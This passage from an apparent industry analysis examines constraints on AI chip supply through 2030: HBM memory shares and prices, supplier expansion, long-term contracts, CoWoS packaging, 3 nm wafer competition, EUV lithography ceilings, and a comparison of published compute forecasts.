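The ratio may be lower because it compares HBM with all other DRAM, some of which comes from older production lines that get fewer gigabytes from a wafer. It would be higher if HBM were compared with only the newest server memory.

The same shares suggest faster HBM growth than the October forecasts do. SK Hynix expects DRAM demand to grow about 25% in 2027. If DRAM output grows as much and HBM's share of it rises from 9% to 13%, HBM output would grow about 80%. TrendForce published the shares in June, before Nvidia and others began planning to put less memory in each chip, so 50% is probably the better estimate.

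If high-bandwidth memory's share of DRAM wafers rose from 22% to 30% and the total stayed the same, 10% fewer wafers would be left for phones, PCs and servers. Manufacturers would have to increase total DRAM wafer production by 11% to avoid that cut.

### What happened to memory prices

HBM and ordinary memory prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. Suppliers and buyers agree on most HBM prices a year ahead, while ordinary DRAM contracts change every quarter. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and early HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). Buyers lost that advantage within months as cloud companies began stocking up on server memory.

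Server DRAM contract prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise another 270% in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). Together, these increases would amount to a sixfold rise in 18 months. But the average HBM price dipped slightly in 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026). Epoch AI reported a spike in HBM prices early that year, but the spike may have affected only memory sold outside the yearly contracts.

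HBM soon became the less profitable use of a wafer. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. HBM needs 2.5 times as many wafers per gigabyte, so an HBM wafer earned at least 1.6 times as much as a DDR5 wafer. A 64% rise in DDR5 prices was enough to remove that advantage, and TrendForce found that server DDR5 overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026.

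On these figures, a wafer of server DRAM would earn about four times as much as a wafer of HBM by the end of 2026 before HBM's 122% price rise, and about twice as much after it. This rough calculation explains why suppliers could demand such a large increase. TrendForce expects them to protect HBM supply even though it would earn them less per wafer, because AI systems need HBM to run and those systems also create demand for server memory.

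The higher HBM price adds about $4,700 to a chip with 288 GB, or 10–12% of the estimated price of a B300. Nvidia reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027 (TrendForce, 2026). An increase of that size would cancel much of the usual 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar.

TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows 50%. This is hard to believe, because their spending on everything else would then fall by 9%. TrendForce also expects AI chip shipments to rise 54% in 2027, which would be difficult with less money for processors, buildings and power equipment.

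### What each supplier is building

SK Hynix plans to have its M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site fully operating in 2027, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). It is also building another factory, M17. The company will spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won in 2025, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

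Samsung plans to start mass-producing HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Micron is already mass-producing 12-layer HBM4. It is expanding HBM at four sites, according to an October headline linked by 许.

The table combines TrendForce's capacity forecasts with Counterpoint Research's forecasts of market share. The third row assumes that total shipments grow 50%.

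| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSV wafers per month, rise by end of 2027 | 200,000 to 260,000 | 180,000 to 280,000 | no figure |
| Share of HBM shipments, 2026 and 2027 | 47%, 39% | 32%, 40% | 20%, 21% |
| Implied growth in shipments, 2027 | about 25% | about 90% | about 60% |

Samsung would thus provide more than half of the additional HBM in 2027, so the forecast depends heavily on a company that recently struggled to get its HBM into Western AI chips. There is good evidence of a recovery, since its HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching about 60% of its HBM sales.

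DRAM wafer capacity is harder to add than TSV equipment because Samsung and SK Hynix are short of cleanroom space and wait a long time for tools. TrendForce expects each company to add capacity for 80,000–100,000 DRAM wafers per month in 2027, but doesn't expect the shortage to ease much before 2028. Samsung's planned increase in TSV capacity would use all of its new wafers, and SK Hynix's would use 60–75%.

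Newer generations of HBM also reduce how much supply each factory adds. Samsung says HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, have larger dies and need more layers of metal wiring. SK Hynix told investors that more factories don't bring an equal increase in supply, because HBM needs more production resources and finer manufacturing processes now add less output than they used to (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

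SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity in five years, which is growth of only about 15% a year (권, 2026, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). HBM supply can grow faster than that if manufacturers shift wafers from other memory, but fewer wafers are left to shift as HBM's share rises.

### Contracts for future output

Memory companies traditionally sold much of their output on short contracts and suffered when prices fell. SK Hynix has now signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers. Most last five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. Customers also pay deposits, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

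SK Hynix calls its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, but this includes sales still under negotiation. Signed agreements cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, signed agreements with ten large memory customers and begun talks with ten more. Samsung aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under contract.

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases. TrendForce expects Nvidia to take 42% of HBM in 2027 and Google 31%. A smaller chip designer may therefore find little memory for sale even if total supply grows as planned.

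SK Hynix also says customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. This is evidence of a shortage, but not of its size, since buyers tend to over-order when supply is short.

Hsiao (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* that such agreements are replacing the industry's pattern of booms and busts, at least for now. Deposits make it expensive for a customer to walk away, and guaranteed sales make a new factory less risky. But these agreements have not yet been through a downturn. In a downturn, the price would still fall to the bottom of the agreed range, and a customer with too much memory could press for new terms, knowing that the supplier wants its future business.

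### What Chinese makers can add

China's largest DRAM company, CXMT, is the most likely new source of HBM. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of the year, helped by a stockpile of foreign tools. But capacity is a poor guide to output while yields are low. Edaily's *3년치 HBM 완판…'AI 고점론’ 지운 SK하이닉스* (2026) links to a report that CXMT is pushing HBM3E into mass production despite a yield of 20%.

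Suppose CXMT has as much capacity as Micron but a third of its yield. It would then make about a third as much HBM, or roughly 7% of world shipments, and its HBM would be of an older generation than HBM4. Huawei is developing HBM through two partner companies, but they were still working at research scale in 2025.

Chinese HBM would mostly go into Chinese AI chips, since US export controls have cut Chinese chip designers off from foreign HBM. Nvidia and Google are unlikely to benefit directly, but they might benefit indirectly if CXMT sold more ordinary DRAM and the Korean companies moved wafers to HBM in response. CXMT has promised server memory with a new, denser cell design by the end of 2026. A researcher at Korea's National NanoFab Center expects mass production to take at least another 18 months, according to *"2040년 HBM 36단·낸드 2000단"…메모리 기술 경쟁 가속* (권, 2026).

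### How long the shortage could last

Forecasters mostly agree that memory will remain scarce in 2027. They disagree about when new factories will catch up with demand.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | July and October | 2027 the worst year; shortage through 2030 | Difficult processes, slow construction |
| Samsung | October | Tight supply through 2028 | Slow construction, larger HBM dies |
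| TrendForce | September to November | HBM price up 121–122% in 2027; DRAM prices rising until mid-2028 | Too few cleanrooms and tools |
| UBS | August | HBM price up about 79% in 2027 | Strong HBM4 and HBM4E pricing |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly in 2027; possible downturn in 2029 | More DRAM capacity, changing demand |
| Some investors | July | DRAM surplus by 2028 | Rapid expansion by suppliers |

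SK Hynix sells memory, so it gains from predictions of a long shortage. On the day its shares began trading on Nasdaq, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said 2027 would be the worst year for the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company was also negotiating 2027 HBM prices at the time.

Banks have interests too. After the TrendForce webinar, Goldman Sachs repeated its advice to buy Samsung and SK Hynix shares. It expects the main suppliers' HBM prices to rise 100–160%. Forecasts of a surplus can help memory buyers resist price increases. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, published its own forecast (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

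TrendForce's forecast for HBM prices in 2027 is now fairly safe. In August it forecast a rise of 70–140%, and in September it raised its central forecast to 121%, according to 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Both Korean suppliers had finished their 2027 HBM negotiations by the end of October, so the figure partly reflects prices already agreed. TrendForce also predicted in November 2025 that HBM prices would fall in 2026, and on its own figures they did.

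Nothing similar supports a forecast for 2029 or 2030. New factories should start to affect DRAM supply in 2028, when Yongin could add to it (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Whether they produce a surplus depends on how much cloud companies spend on AI that year, and memory companies have no special knowledge of that.

Past cycles are a reason to doubt that the memory shortage will be permanent. SK Hynix's operating profit fell from about 21 trillion won in 2018 to less than 3 trillion in 2019, after cloud companies that had stocked up on memory cut their orders. It lost nearly 8 trillion won in 2023, when sales of PCs and phones slumped after the pandemic. Factories take years to build, so companies that expand when prices are high often get the new capacity after demand has weakened. SK Hynix earned 83 trillion won in the third quarter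 of 2026, an operating margin of 80%, and profits that high give every supplier a reason to expand.

The shared production lines could make a surplus worse. If AI companies needed a quarter less HBM than planned in 2027, suppliers could move 7.5% of all DRAM wafers back to ordinary memory, raising its output by 11%. That is nearly half of a normal year's growth, and it would come when AI companies were probably buying less server memory too.

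To prepare for this, SK Hynix is putting up factory buildings early but will open cleanrooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. This should make any surplus smaller than in earlier cycles if Samsung and Micron are equally cautious. It also means the company's output in 2029 depends on decisions it hasn't made yet. Investors were not reassured, and in late October its shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, even after rising 11% on the day of its results.

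A shortage through 2027 is likely, because no supplier can finish enough new factories sooner. It will probably continue into 2028 if AI spending keeps growing. It could last to 2030, but the evidence for that is mostly claims by a company that would profit from the shortage.

### Making more chips with shorter stacks

Chip designers can supply more chips with the same amount of memory by putting less in each one. A chip with eight 12-layer stacks uses 96 DRAM dies, while one with eight 8-layer stacks uses 64. The dies in a million of the first chip would be enough for 1.5 million of the second, each with a third less memory. Slightly better stacking yields would add a few per cent to that number.

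Nvidia is considering this for Rubin Ultra, which it originally planned to sell with up to 1 TB of memory. In June, TrendForce still expected 384 GB per GPU. By August, Nvidia was testing samples with 192 GB and 256 GB, according to Korean coverage of Liu and Liu's report in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*. If each GPU has eight stacks, these capacities match the following arrangements.

| Stack type | Memory per die | Memory per chip | Chips per 96 million dies |
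|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4 (as in Rubin) | 3 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 million |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 3 GB | 192 GB | 1.5 million |
| 12-layer HBM4E | 4 GB | 384 GB | 1.0 million |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 4 GB | 256 GB | 1.5 million |

By September, Nvidia was reportedly moving towards 8-layer HBM (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM4 to overtake 12-layer in the second half of 2027. SK Hynix says it has planned for this and doesn't expect demand in gigabytes to fall by a third, because moving to HBM4E's larger-capacity dies offsets much of the reduction in layers.

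Memory in shorter stacks costs more per gigabyte because each stack needs its own base die. TrendForce put the premium at 10–20% in September and 5–10% in October. At the average price expected for 2027, 288 GB in 12-layer stacks would cost about $8,500, while 192 GB in 8-layer stacks would cost $6,000–6,800, saving the chip designer 20–30% on memory per chip. Memory makers would still earn more from the same number of memory dies, because 1.5 million 192 GB sets would bring in $9.0–10.2 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for a million 288 GB sets.

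Using fewer layers in each memory stack need not reduce bandwidth. The number of stacks, the width of their connections and their speed determine how much data a chip can read each second, while the number of layers mainly determines capacity. SemiAnalysis therefore sees the move to fewer layers as a way to get more bandwidth for the money, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*.

The effect on a data centre depends on whether it can use the extra chips. A rack of 72 chips with 288 GB each can hold the weights of Kimi K2.6 and the caches of about 4,460 agents with 129,000 tokens each. With 192 GB per chip, it can hold about 2,940 caches. But the same DRAM dies would supply one and a half times as many racks, which together would hold about 4,400 caches and have 50% more bandwidth. The total space for caches falls slightly because every rack needs its own copy of the weights, and the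 loss is larger for bigger models.

A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can't just add 50% more racks. With shorter stacks, it would have less memory for the same number of chips, and operators would have to move idle agents' caches to slower storage more often. Each chip would also still need the same other parts, so making 50% more chips would take 50% more logic dies, base dies and packaging.

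## Limits from packaging, leading-edge wafers and lithography machines

With shorter memory stacks, the same amount of DRAM would supply 50% more chips, but TSMC would have to package all of them. Its packaging capacity in 2026 roughly matches the available HBM. If designers switch to shorter stacks, packaging could again become a tighter limit than memory in 2027.

### Packaging capacity

Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity figures from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. The growth column compares the middle of each range.

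| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

TSMC's percentage growth is slowing, but it still adds about 30,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. If capacity rises steadily through 2026, the year's total will be about 1.02 million wafers. At 14.4 working packages per wafer, that is enough for 14.7 million chips the size of a B300, and suppliers will ship enough HBM for about 14 million. Smaller chips don't change the comparison much, because they also have fewer memory stacks.

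If TSMC adds another 30,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity in 2027, it could package about 20 million B300-size chips, slightly fewer than the 21 million for which there would be enough memory at 288 GB each. With 8-layer stacks and 192 GB per chip, there would be enough memory for 32 million chips, but packaging them would take 2.2 million wafers, 60% more than TSMC could process. Most of that extra demand would come after mid-2027, once 8-layer HBM4 overtakes 12-layer HBM4.

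TSMC can expand packaging faster than chipmaking. It raised CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in two years, whereas a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Packaging is much simpler, as Dylan Patel explained in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Customers also have a strong incentive to pay for more packaging, because a CoWoS-L wafer costs about $17,000 and holds B300s that Nvidia sells for roughly $550,000–700,000.

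### Why larger packages use more wafers

Designers are putting more silicon into each package, and large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. The next table applies the B300 layout used earlier to a smaller and a larger package.

| Package | Size | Packages per wafer | Logic dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die, 4 stacks | 53 × 26 mm | 35 | 35 |
| Two dies, 8 stacks (B300) | 53 × 52 mm | 16 | 32 |
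| Four dies, 16 stacks | 53 × 104 mm | 6 | 24 |

Doubling the size of the B300's package would cut the number that fit on a wafer from 16 to 6, so each wafer would carry a quarter fewer logic dies. A failed package would also waste twice as much memory. In the March interview, Dwarkesh said Rubin Ultra would have four dies. Nvidia has since tested smaller memory capacities, which may mean a smaller package.

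Square panels would waste less space than round wafers. A 300 mm square panel has only 27% more area than a wafer's usable circle, but it would hold 25 two-die packages instead of 16, or 10 four-die packages instead of 6. Manufacturers need new equipment to handle panels and have to keep them flat while bonding the dies, so panels are unlikely to add much capacity in 2027.

Other companies can do some of the packaging sooner. Outside packagers such as ASE and Amkor can mount finished interposers on their substrates, which frees TSMC capacity for the steps only it performs. Intel's EMIB process puts small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it needs no interposer and uses none of TSMC's CoWoS wafers. But designers have to lay out a chip for EMIB from the start. EMIB can therefore be used for future chips but can't quickly increase the number of B300s or Rubins packaged.

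### Competition for 3 nm wafers

AI chips used only a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, but Nvidia is moving from 5 nm to 3 nm with Rubin, and Apple and other companies already use 3 nm for phone and PC processors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's 3 nm output rose from 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while its 5 nm output rose from 347,000 to 576,000.

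Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. He counts only the servers' power draw, not cooling. We derived a rate of 156,000 wafers per million Rubins earlier from his firm's figures, and at that rate a gigawatt would be about 350,000 GPUs.

At its late-2025 pace, TSMC makes 1.6 million 3 nm wafers a year, enough for 29 GW of Rubin GPUs if it makes nothing else on the process. At the same wafer use per gigawatt, the 70 GW that Patel expects the world to add in 2028 would take 3.9 million wafers. Some of those chips will use 2 nm instead, but AI chip designers can't get enough wafers just by taking them from phone chips.

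Smartphones use too few wafers to meet AI companies' demand. The estimate by Chiam and colleagues implies about 436,000 3 nm wafers for smartphones in 2026. Diverting all of them to AI would make 2.8 million Rubin GPUs, or 8 GW, and AI companies could make this switch only once.

Falling phone sales will free fewer 3 nm wafers than the size of the drop suggests. Patel's firm projected in March that expensive memory would reduce smartphone sales from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. He expects most of the decline to be in cheap and mid-range phones, which mostly use chips made on older processes.

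### How far AI buyers can outbid Apple

AI chip designers can afford to pay far more for wafers than phone makers. A 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000 and is enough for roughly 6.4 Rubin GPUs, so doubling its price would add about $3,100 to each GPU, or 6–8% of the price of a B300. The same wafer holds about 610 phone processors of 100 mm², and doubling its price would add $33 to each, before allowing for defects. Phone makers would have trouble absorbing that on top of higher memory prices. Patel estimates that the DRAM in an iPhone already costs Apple about $100 more than it used to.

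However, TSMC doesn't auction its wafers. Patel doubts that TSMC would drop Apple, but expects it to supply a little less than Apple orders and to ask Apple to pay in advance, as AI companies already offer to do. Designers also need more than a year to prepare a chip for a new process, so they can't move to 2 nm just because wafers become available.

According to Patel, Apple has most of TSMC's 2 nm output in 2026 and will have closer to half in 2027. He expects its share to fall sharply after that. The first customer for A16, a later version of the 2 nm process, is an AI company. AI chips should therefore get most of their 2 nm wafers from factories TSMC is still building or equipping, with few taken from Apple.

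### When new factories will help

TSMC spent about $100 billion on factories and equipment over three years, according to a SemiAnalysis article that Dwarkesh quoted. Factories take two to three years to build, so one begun in 2026 will produce little before 2028 or 2029. Patel says that when Google asked for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find 5–10% more for 2026.

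Patel considers cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their tools, the tightest manufacturing limit in 2026 and 2027. Equipment orders suggest that chipmakers are now building quickly. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the company's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that customers were announcing new factories and bringing their plans forward, but still expected to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

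Samsung and Intel could supply some of the missing logic wafers. Samsung makes Nvidia's new AI chip, the LPU, and Tesla has ordered robot chips from Samsung's Texas factory. But TSMC has about 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity. Patel thinks that if the world lost Taiwan's factories, Intel and Samsung could support only 10 to 20 GW of new AI chips a year by the end of the decade.

### The argument for an EUV ceiling

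More cleanrooms help only if chipmakers have machines to put in them. Patel argued in March that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI chips will be ASML's output of EUV machines. An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern across a whole wafer in each pass, and a wafer needs many passes. Patel's calculation follows.

- A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt need 1.1 million.
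- The DRAM and 5 nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes per gigawatt. This implies roughly five passes per DRAM wafer.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines for every gigawatt of chips made per year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.
- Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. ASML would make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
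- Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 GW of new AI chips a year, if no other product used the machines.

The obstacle is ASML's supply chain rather than the price of its machines. By Patel's estimate, 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, and the machines make chips for many years. Each machine needs about 18 precisely curved mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML also has to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer, and reassemble and test it, which takes many months.

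### ASML's plans since March

ASML could ship more than 100 standard EUV machines in 2028, two years before Patel expected it to pass 100 a year. It expects to ship about 65 in 2026, over 50% more than in 2025. In July it planned about 85 for 2027 and was studying 110 for 2028, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Fouquet said ASML could pass 100 a year in its existing buildings.

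By October, Fouquet was saying that ASML's planned supply "for both 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet the demand", and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September and is now looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028.

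ASML's statement is good evidence that Patel was right about the timing, because chipmakers are already ordering more machines than ASML can promise. The statement doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Chipmakers base their orders on their own forecasts of AI spending, and could cut those orders if that spending slowed.

### How much each machine can do

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of ASML's rating for its current model, 230. A commenter on SemiWiki, discussing the article by Chiam and colleagues, noted that ASML rates recent models at 165 to 220 wafers an hour, two to three times Patel's figure, and suggested a ceiling of 400–500 GW instead of 200. The commenter, who did not claim to be an expert, wondered whether chipmakers expose wafers to more light than the ratings assume, which would slow the machines.

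The number of EUV machines in use is one way to test this. At the late-2025 rate, the world makes 4.3 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers a year. Even if every wafer needed 20 EUV passes, which is more than 5 nm requires, the total would be 87 million passes a year, and 67 machines could do that at 165 wafers an hour. To keep the other 180 to 230 machines busy, memory companies would have to make about 50 to 60 million DRAM wafers a year with five EUV passes each. TrendForce's HBM figures imply that the whole industry makes only about 26 million DRAM wafers a year.

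At 75 wafers an hour, the logic wafers would need about 147 machines. The remaining machines could handle 12 to 18 million DRAM wafers, which is plausible because older types of DRAM don't need EUV. The test is rough because some machines are new or reserved for development, but it supports an average close to Patel's figure for the machines now installed.

The figure is probably too low for 2030. Patel said in the interview that he was leaving out improvements in speed for simplicity. ASML expects 30% more machines in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines, because the average machine will be faster. A new model rated at 260 wafers an hour will ship in small numbers in 2027 and more widely from 2028.

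The table shows the ceiling under different assumptions. It starts from 275 existing machines and adds the 65, 85 and 110 that ASML plans for 2026, 2027 and 2028. In the rows with faster new machines, the existing ones handle 75 wafers an hour, those shipped in 2026 and 2027 handle 105, and later ones handle 118. Each speed is about 45% of the machine's rating, the ratio of 75 to 165.

| Assumptions | Machines | Ceiling in 2030 |
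|---|---|---|
| Patel's calculation | 700 | 200 GW |
| ASML ships 110 a year from 2028 to 2030 | 755 | 220 GW |
| ASML's output also grows 30% in 2029 and 2030 | 864 | 250 GW |
| 110 a year, faster new machines | 755 | 290 GW |
| Same, without machines shipped in 2030 | 645 | 240 GW |
| Patel's calculation at 165 wafers an hour | 700 | 440 GW |

About 240 GW seems the most reasonable of these ceilings, because machines shipped during 2030 will do little work that year. Upgrades to existing machines could raise it without extra factory space, and ASML expects its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow about 50% in 2026. Making the 275 older machines 20% faster would raise the ceiling by another 16 GW.

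Chip designs could instead lower the ceiling by requiring more EUV passes. ASML says both logic and DRAM makers are using more EUV in newer processes, partly because one EUV pass can replace several passes on older machines. If a gigawatt of chips needed 2.5 million EUV passes instead of 2 million, the ceiling would drop by a fifth.

### What the ceiling means for AI

AI companies would reach the ceiling only if almost every EUV machine in the world were making chips for them, and chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. With half of the capacity, AI companies would get about 120 GW of new chips in 2030. That is more than twice the 52 GW a year that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants by then, but several companies have ambitions on that scale.

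Assuming the same speeds as in the table, chipmakers should have enough EUV capacity by the start of 2028 to make about 140 GW of AI chips a year. The 70 GW that Patel forecasts for that year would use half of this capacity. Serious competition for EUV capacity is therefore plausible in 2028, but reaching an absolute limit is not.

If the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold and chips become a third more energy-efficient annually, the gigawatts added will grow about 1.9-fold a year. Starting from 70 GW in 2028, AI would need about 130 GW in 2029 and 250 GW in 2030, slightly more than the world's entire EUV capacity could support. Corrections to Patel's arithmetic therefore matter less than they seem to. At this growth rate, AI would reach a ceiling of 290 GW only about seven months later than one of 200 GW, and a ceiling of 440 GW only 15 months later.

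AI chip production may never get that close to the EUV limit. HBM shipments are set to grow only about 1.5-fold in 2027, so a memory shortage could slow chip production well before AI needs most of the world's EUV machines.

### Ways around the machines

ASML's newer EUV machines, called high-NA, print finer patterns, so one pass can replace several. Intel already uses them in volume production for some layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. TSMC makes most AI chips, so high-NA will probably do little to increase AI chip supply before then.

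Memory makers hope to reduce their need for EUV with 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically to get far more memory from each EUV pass. Patel expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next, and says factories will need extensive new equipment to make it. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to be making many.

Dwarkesh suggested a simpler solution, making AI chips on TSMC's old 7 nm process. Chipmakers can print 7 nm chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines, and ASML ships about 130 of the advanced deep-ultraviolet models a year. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a Blackwell GPU does a little over three times as many. Some of that gain came from design improvements that engineers could also use in a new 7 nm chip.

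Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the gap. A model has to be split across more chips when each chip is weaker, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He said Blackwell had about 20 times the performance of Hopper when running DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

But this comparison partly supports Dwarkesh, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process. The 20-fold gain must have come from packaging, networking and other design changes, and Patel agrees that designers could bring some of these to 7 nm. He thinks companies might turn to 7 nm if they are desperate enough for computing power. For the same amount of computing, they would need more electricity, more packages and probably more HBM, and packages and HBM are already scarce.

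## Forecasts of chip numbers to 2030 and how they have fared

A shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines could limit AI chip output around 2030, but in most published forecasts something else slows growth sooner. The forecasts use different units, including chips, H100 equivalents (H100e), gigawatts and dollars. When converted to H100e, several imply a world stock of 100 to 140 million at the end of 2027. For 2030, the highest forecast is about twice the lowest.

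### The main forecasts

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI expected AI chip output to grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year, limited mainly by packaging and memory. Pilz's team later used the same range in its supercomputer projection.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, modelled chip supply for AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model multiplies two yearly growth rates:

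growth in computing power = growth in chip output × growth in speed per unit of chip area = 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2

Dean expected packaging and HBM makers to double their raw capacity every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The 1.35 figure continues a historical trend. At about this rate, the world's stock would rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. After that, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year.

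The AI Futures Project also estimated that AI data centres would need 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects only about 370 GW a year later, mainly because EUV machines limit supply. In its forecast, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. At that rate, the world would add 74 GW in 2031, barely more than the 70 GW Dylan Patel expects for 2028. In effect, the forecast implies that annual additions will level off late in the decade.

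The consultancy Roland Berger is more pessimistic. Its *Watt's up in AI* (2025) forecasts 212 GW by 2030, with 34 GW added that year, and treats CoWoS packaging as the limit. The total includes ordinary processors but leaves out servers on companies' own premises. The forecast already looks too low. TSMC's packaging capacity in 2026 is enough for 14.7 million chips the size of a B300, which would draw about 31 GW at the 2,090 watts Epoch AI allows for a GB200. For additions to be only 34 GW in 2030, packaging capacity would have to stop growing almost immediately.

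DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts shipments for each supplier and a total of 25.95 million chips in 2027, up 64.5%. It lists shortages of HBM and of the special glass cloth, substrates and circuit boards that go under and around the chips.

Two recent forecasts are in dollars. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to grow 60% in 2027 and then much more slowly, according to 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026).

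| Forecast | Date | Unit | Method | Growth per year | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2024 | Chips made | Factory expansion | 1.3–2 | Packaging, HBM |
| AI 2027 (Dean) | April 2025 | H100e in stock | Factory expansion × chip efficiency | 2.25 to 2027 | Packaging, HBM |
| Roland Berger | November 2025 | GW in stock | Packaging capacity | 1.2 in 2030 | Packaging |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | H100e | Spending × performance per dollar | 2–3 | Spending |
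| Europe 2031 | 2026 | GW in stock | Slowing trend | 2.2, falling to 1.25 | EUV machines |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | Chips shipped | Shipments by supplier | 1.65 in 2027 | HBM, substrates, glass cloth |
| Nvidia | November 2026 | Revenue | Company guidance | 1.75 in fiscal 2028 | None given |
| SemiAnalysis | November 2026 | Spending on chips | Shipments × price | 1.6 in 2027, then 1.05–1.21 | Lab revenue, finance, power |

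The growth rates in the table can't be compared directly, since revenue can grow 75% while the number of chips grows 18%.

### SemiAnalysis's November cut

SemiAnalysis revised its model on 13 November 2026, only 11 days after the previous version. The next table shows yearly totals calculated from the growth rates and percentage cuts that 456X Semi-AI gives.

| Year | New forecast | Previous forecast | Change |
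|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392bn | $392bn | almost none |
| 2027 | $627bn | $774bn | −19% |
| 2028 | $759bn | $1,050bn | −28% |
| 2029 | $796bn | $1,350bn | −41% |
| 2030 | $923bn | $1,540bn | −40% |

Lower prices explain about two-thirds of the cut in forecast spending for 2030. SemiAnalysis reduced spending by 40% but the area of logic silicon by only 15% and memory by 12%, so spending per unit of silicon area is 29% lower than in the previous version. For 2028, however, it cut memory by 30% and spending by 28%, which means it expects lower volume that year than it did before. Its cuts for later years mostly reflect cheaper chips.

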